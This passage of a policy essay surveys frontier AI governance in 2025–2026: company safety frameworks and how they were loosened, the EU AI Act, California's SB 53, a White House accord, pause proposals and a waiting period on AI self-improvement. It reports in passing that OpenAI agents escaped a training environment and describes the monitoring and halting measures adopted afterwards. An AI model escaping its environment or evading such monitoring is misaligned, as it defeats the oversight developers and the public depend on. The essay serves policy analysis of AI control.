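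Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument about who holds the evidence. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The company gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore gives its main conclusions about risk but not most of the reasons for them. A legislator who insisted on seeing the evidence before acting would have to wait for the company's permission.

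### Thresholds that companies set in advance

The large developers had already tried an early norm of the kind the experts suggested. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed with a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a framework in May 2024. Under such policies, people could agree on how to respond to a dangerous capability even if they disagreed about when it would arrive.

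The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

| Date | Company | What happened | The commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, and reserved the right to relax its requirements | Loosened |
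| May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and applied stricter safeguards | Kept |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and added safeguards | Kept |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrew its flat promise to stop training by itself if safeguards lagged | Dropped |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, slowed some training, then released the model with added protections | Kept, by its own account |

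OpenAI's change of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's change had a similar motive. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company saw little use in stopping alone while competitors carried on. Both companies kept their easier commitment, which was to add safeguards, but weakened the one that might have caused them to fall behind competitors.

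Astra was the hardest test so far. OpenAI set the "Critical" level for hacking in 2023, about three years before the first model met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI was slower to do the work that the threshold called for. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did in the weeks after its agents broke out. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also put untrusted code behind stronger isolation. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. After the breakout, it began to require monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any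 model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and of every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors now alert staff, who should halt the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity being monitored.

Because of the early norm, OpenAI asked the question on time and had a reason to slow down, but it built much of the protection only after an accident. It also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were enough. The three Pentagon officials who conduct senior review have the same discretion, but they do not sell the weapons they review.

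### Law and pledges

The EU AI Act was the first broad law to cover frontier models. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, summarise their training data and respect copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

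The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU members keep control of those matters. A model on general sale remains subject to the Act even if armies also buy it. The exemption would probably cover a version built only for an army and targeting software like Maven's, the kinds of system this history is about.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which most rules don't cover. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of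 up to $1 million for each violation. It made the companies' voluntary frameworks enforceable in court, although each company still writes its own and can amend it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so it largely doesn't cover military use either.

SB 53 grew out of the argument about evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Li and two others who signed the *Science* article led that group, and its report helped shape the new law. In June 2026 Amodei, who had long supported transparency rules, wrote that they were no longer enough.

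A more technical weakness is the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If those figures count every stage of training, the law's rules for new frontier models do not apply to some of the strongest models on sale, a flaw similar to one in the 1899 ban on gas shells.

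Developers disagree about what should happen to such state laws. One frontier developer has proposed copying SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois into federal law, and then barring states from making their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with it.

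The only federal measure so far is a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. The companies they audit will also pay them. The accord is voluntary, and a company can leave it as easily as Google deleted its weapons pledge. Its advantage is speed, since the first deadline falls about three months after the signing.

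### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the industry to build a verifiable way to slow or pause development before anyone needed it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It had in mind a pause triggered by recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Critics noted that the appeal came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Some researchers saw the appeal as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

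On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatures within a few days, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary. Unlike Google's staff in 2018, who had objected to one contract, these employees were objecting to the speed of their own industry, and many of the people who set that speed signed too.

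They turned to the government because none of the companies wants to slow down alone. Each would be safer if all of them slowed, but each gains by carrying on while the others wait. Amodei has argued that companies can also compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He reports that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, rival companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company staying in front to set an example also pushes the others to build superintelligence faster.

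#### Amodei's plan

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan for legislation at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes risk assessments, compulsory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on self-improvement, and public control over the pace of development. The plan would let the government block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He thinks a full pause would be neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

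Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days, or possibly longer in the future, before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These small unilateral pauses came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to stop on its own.

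Critics who favour a slowdown found these steps too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the delays. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Fourteen-day waits would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. He would rather pause AI research now and negotiate with China, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead.

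Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate us from the most dangerous models. A 14-day wait for each generation would then total 84 days.

#### OpenAI's limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI reports that it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how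 much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They want to measure progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

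log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants companies not to cross a common limit until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Companies split text into tokens differently, which spoils simple comparisons. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the logarithms add up to −900 for each. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300:

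900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

900 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.69

The second model would appear to have entered the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, while the first would seem far from it. Companies could correct for this by scoring each other's models per word or per character. Kaplan's objection is harder to answer. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

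### The waiting period against the five conditions

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is the most specific of these proposals, so it is the easiest to test against the conditions under which early norms on weapons have held.

Under the rule, companies would go two or three months without using their newest model as a researcher, though they would keep the previous one. That loss is modest if every competitor also waits, but large for a company that waits alone, because Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The loss will also grow as models do more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

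The rule is harder to apply than a ban on blinding. Someone has to decide when a model has "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Someone must also separate research that makes models stronger from research that makes them safer, though one experiment can do both. Amodei concedes that self-improvement runs along a spectrum, from tidying up code to models that build their own successors. A rule that barred a new model from all AI research for 90 days would be clearer, but it would also delay safety work.

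The proposal is well timed. Companies already use AI heavily in research, so the danger can't be dismissed as science fiction, but no model yet builds its successor without people. There may not be much time to adopt such a rule. Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is twice as long as the proposed 90-day wait.

Whether one party can drop a rule depends on the rule's form. Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment whenever it likes. A federal law would bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait under such a law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes an international slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control.

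The last condition, that others would notice a breach, is met as poorly here as it is for drones that pick their own targets. Outsiders cannot see what a company's models do on its own computers. Evaluators inside the company could check the logs, so Amodei's fourth proposal depends on his third. METR's redacted report shows the limits of this, since an evaluator who is not allowed to publish the evidence cannot prove a breach to a rival, though a regulator with the power to read everything could.

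By these standards, the wait is well timed and its burden is small enough to accept, but it is poorly defined and hard to verify. A law requiring resident evaluators would solve much of the verification problem. The wait also needs a technical definition, which nobody has published. Until one exists, the wait will probably be most useful as practice, a point Lifland also makes about the 14-day version.

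### Capabilities already in use

Companies, armies and the public already rely on some of what frontier models can do, and have yet to see the rest.

| Capability | Position in December 2026 | What a norm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing military targets | In use | Set a minimum time for checking, require records |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | On general release since September | Restrict access, monitor use, give defenders a head start |
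| Doing part of AI research | In use, and growing | Limit and measure it |
| Selecting and attacking targets as the controller of a weapon | No public evidence of use | Forbid it or set conditions in advance |
| Building a successor without people | Not yet possible | Forbid it or set conditions in advance |

Norms for the first three come late. No developer is going to take AI out of its research, just as no navy would give up its guns, so the norms will probably accept the practice and add conditions, as the Pentagon did for the Phalanx in 2012. Such conditions can still save lives. For example, requiring at least several minutes to check each target would change the kind of work that Israeli officers described in Gaza, if their account is right.

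An outright prohibition is still possible for the last two rows, and nobody would have to give up anything they now use. OpenAI writes of a "closing window" in which governments can set safeguards before capabilities outgrow the institutions that govern them. The nearest opportunity to prohibit an AI model from controlling a weapon is the Pentagon's overdue rewrite of its directive. For AI that builds its own successor, there has so far been only one company's 14-day experiment. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, when the White House's minimum standards are due.
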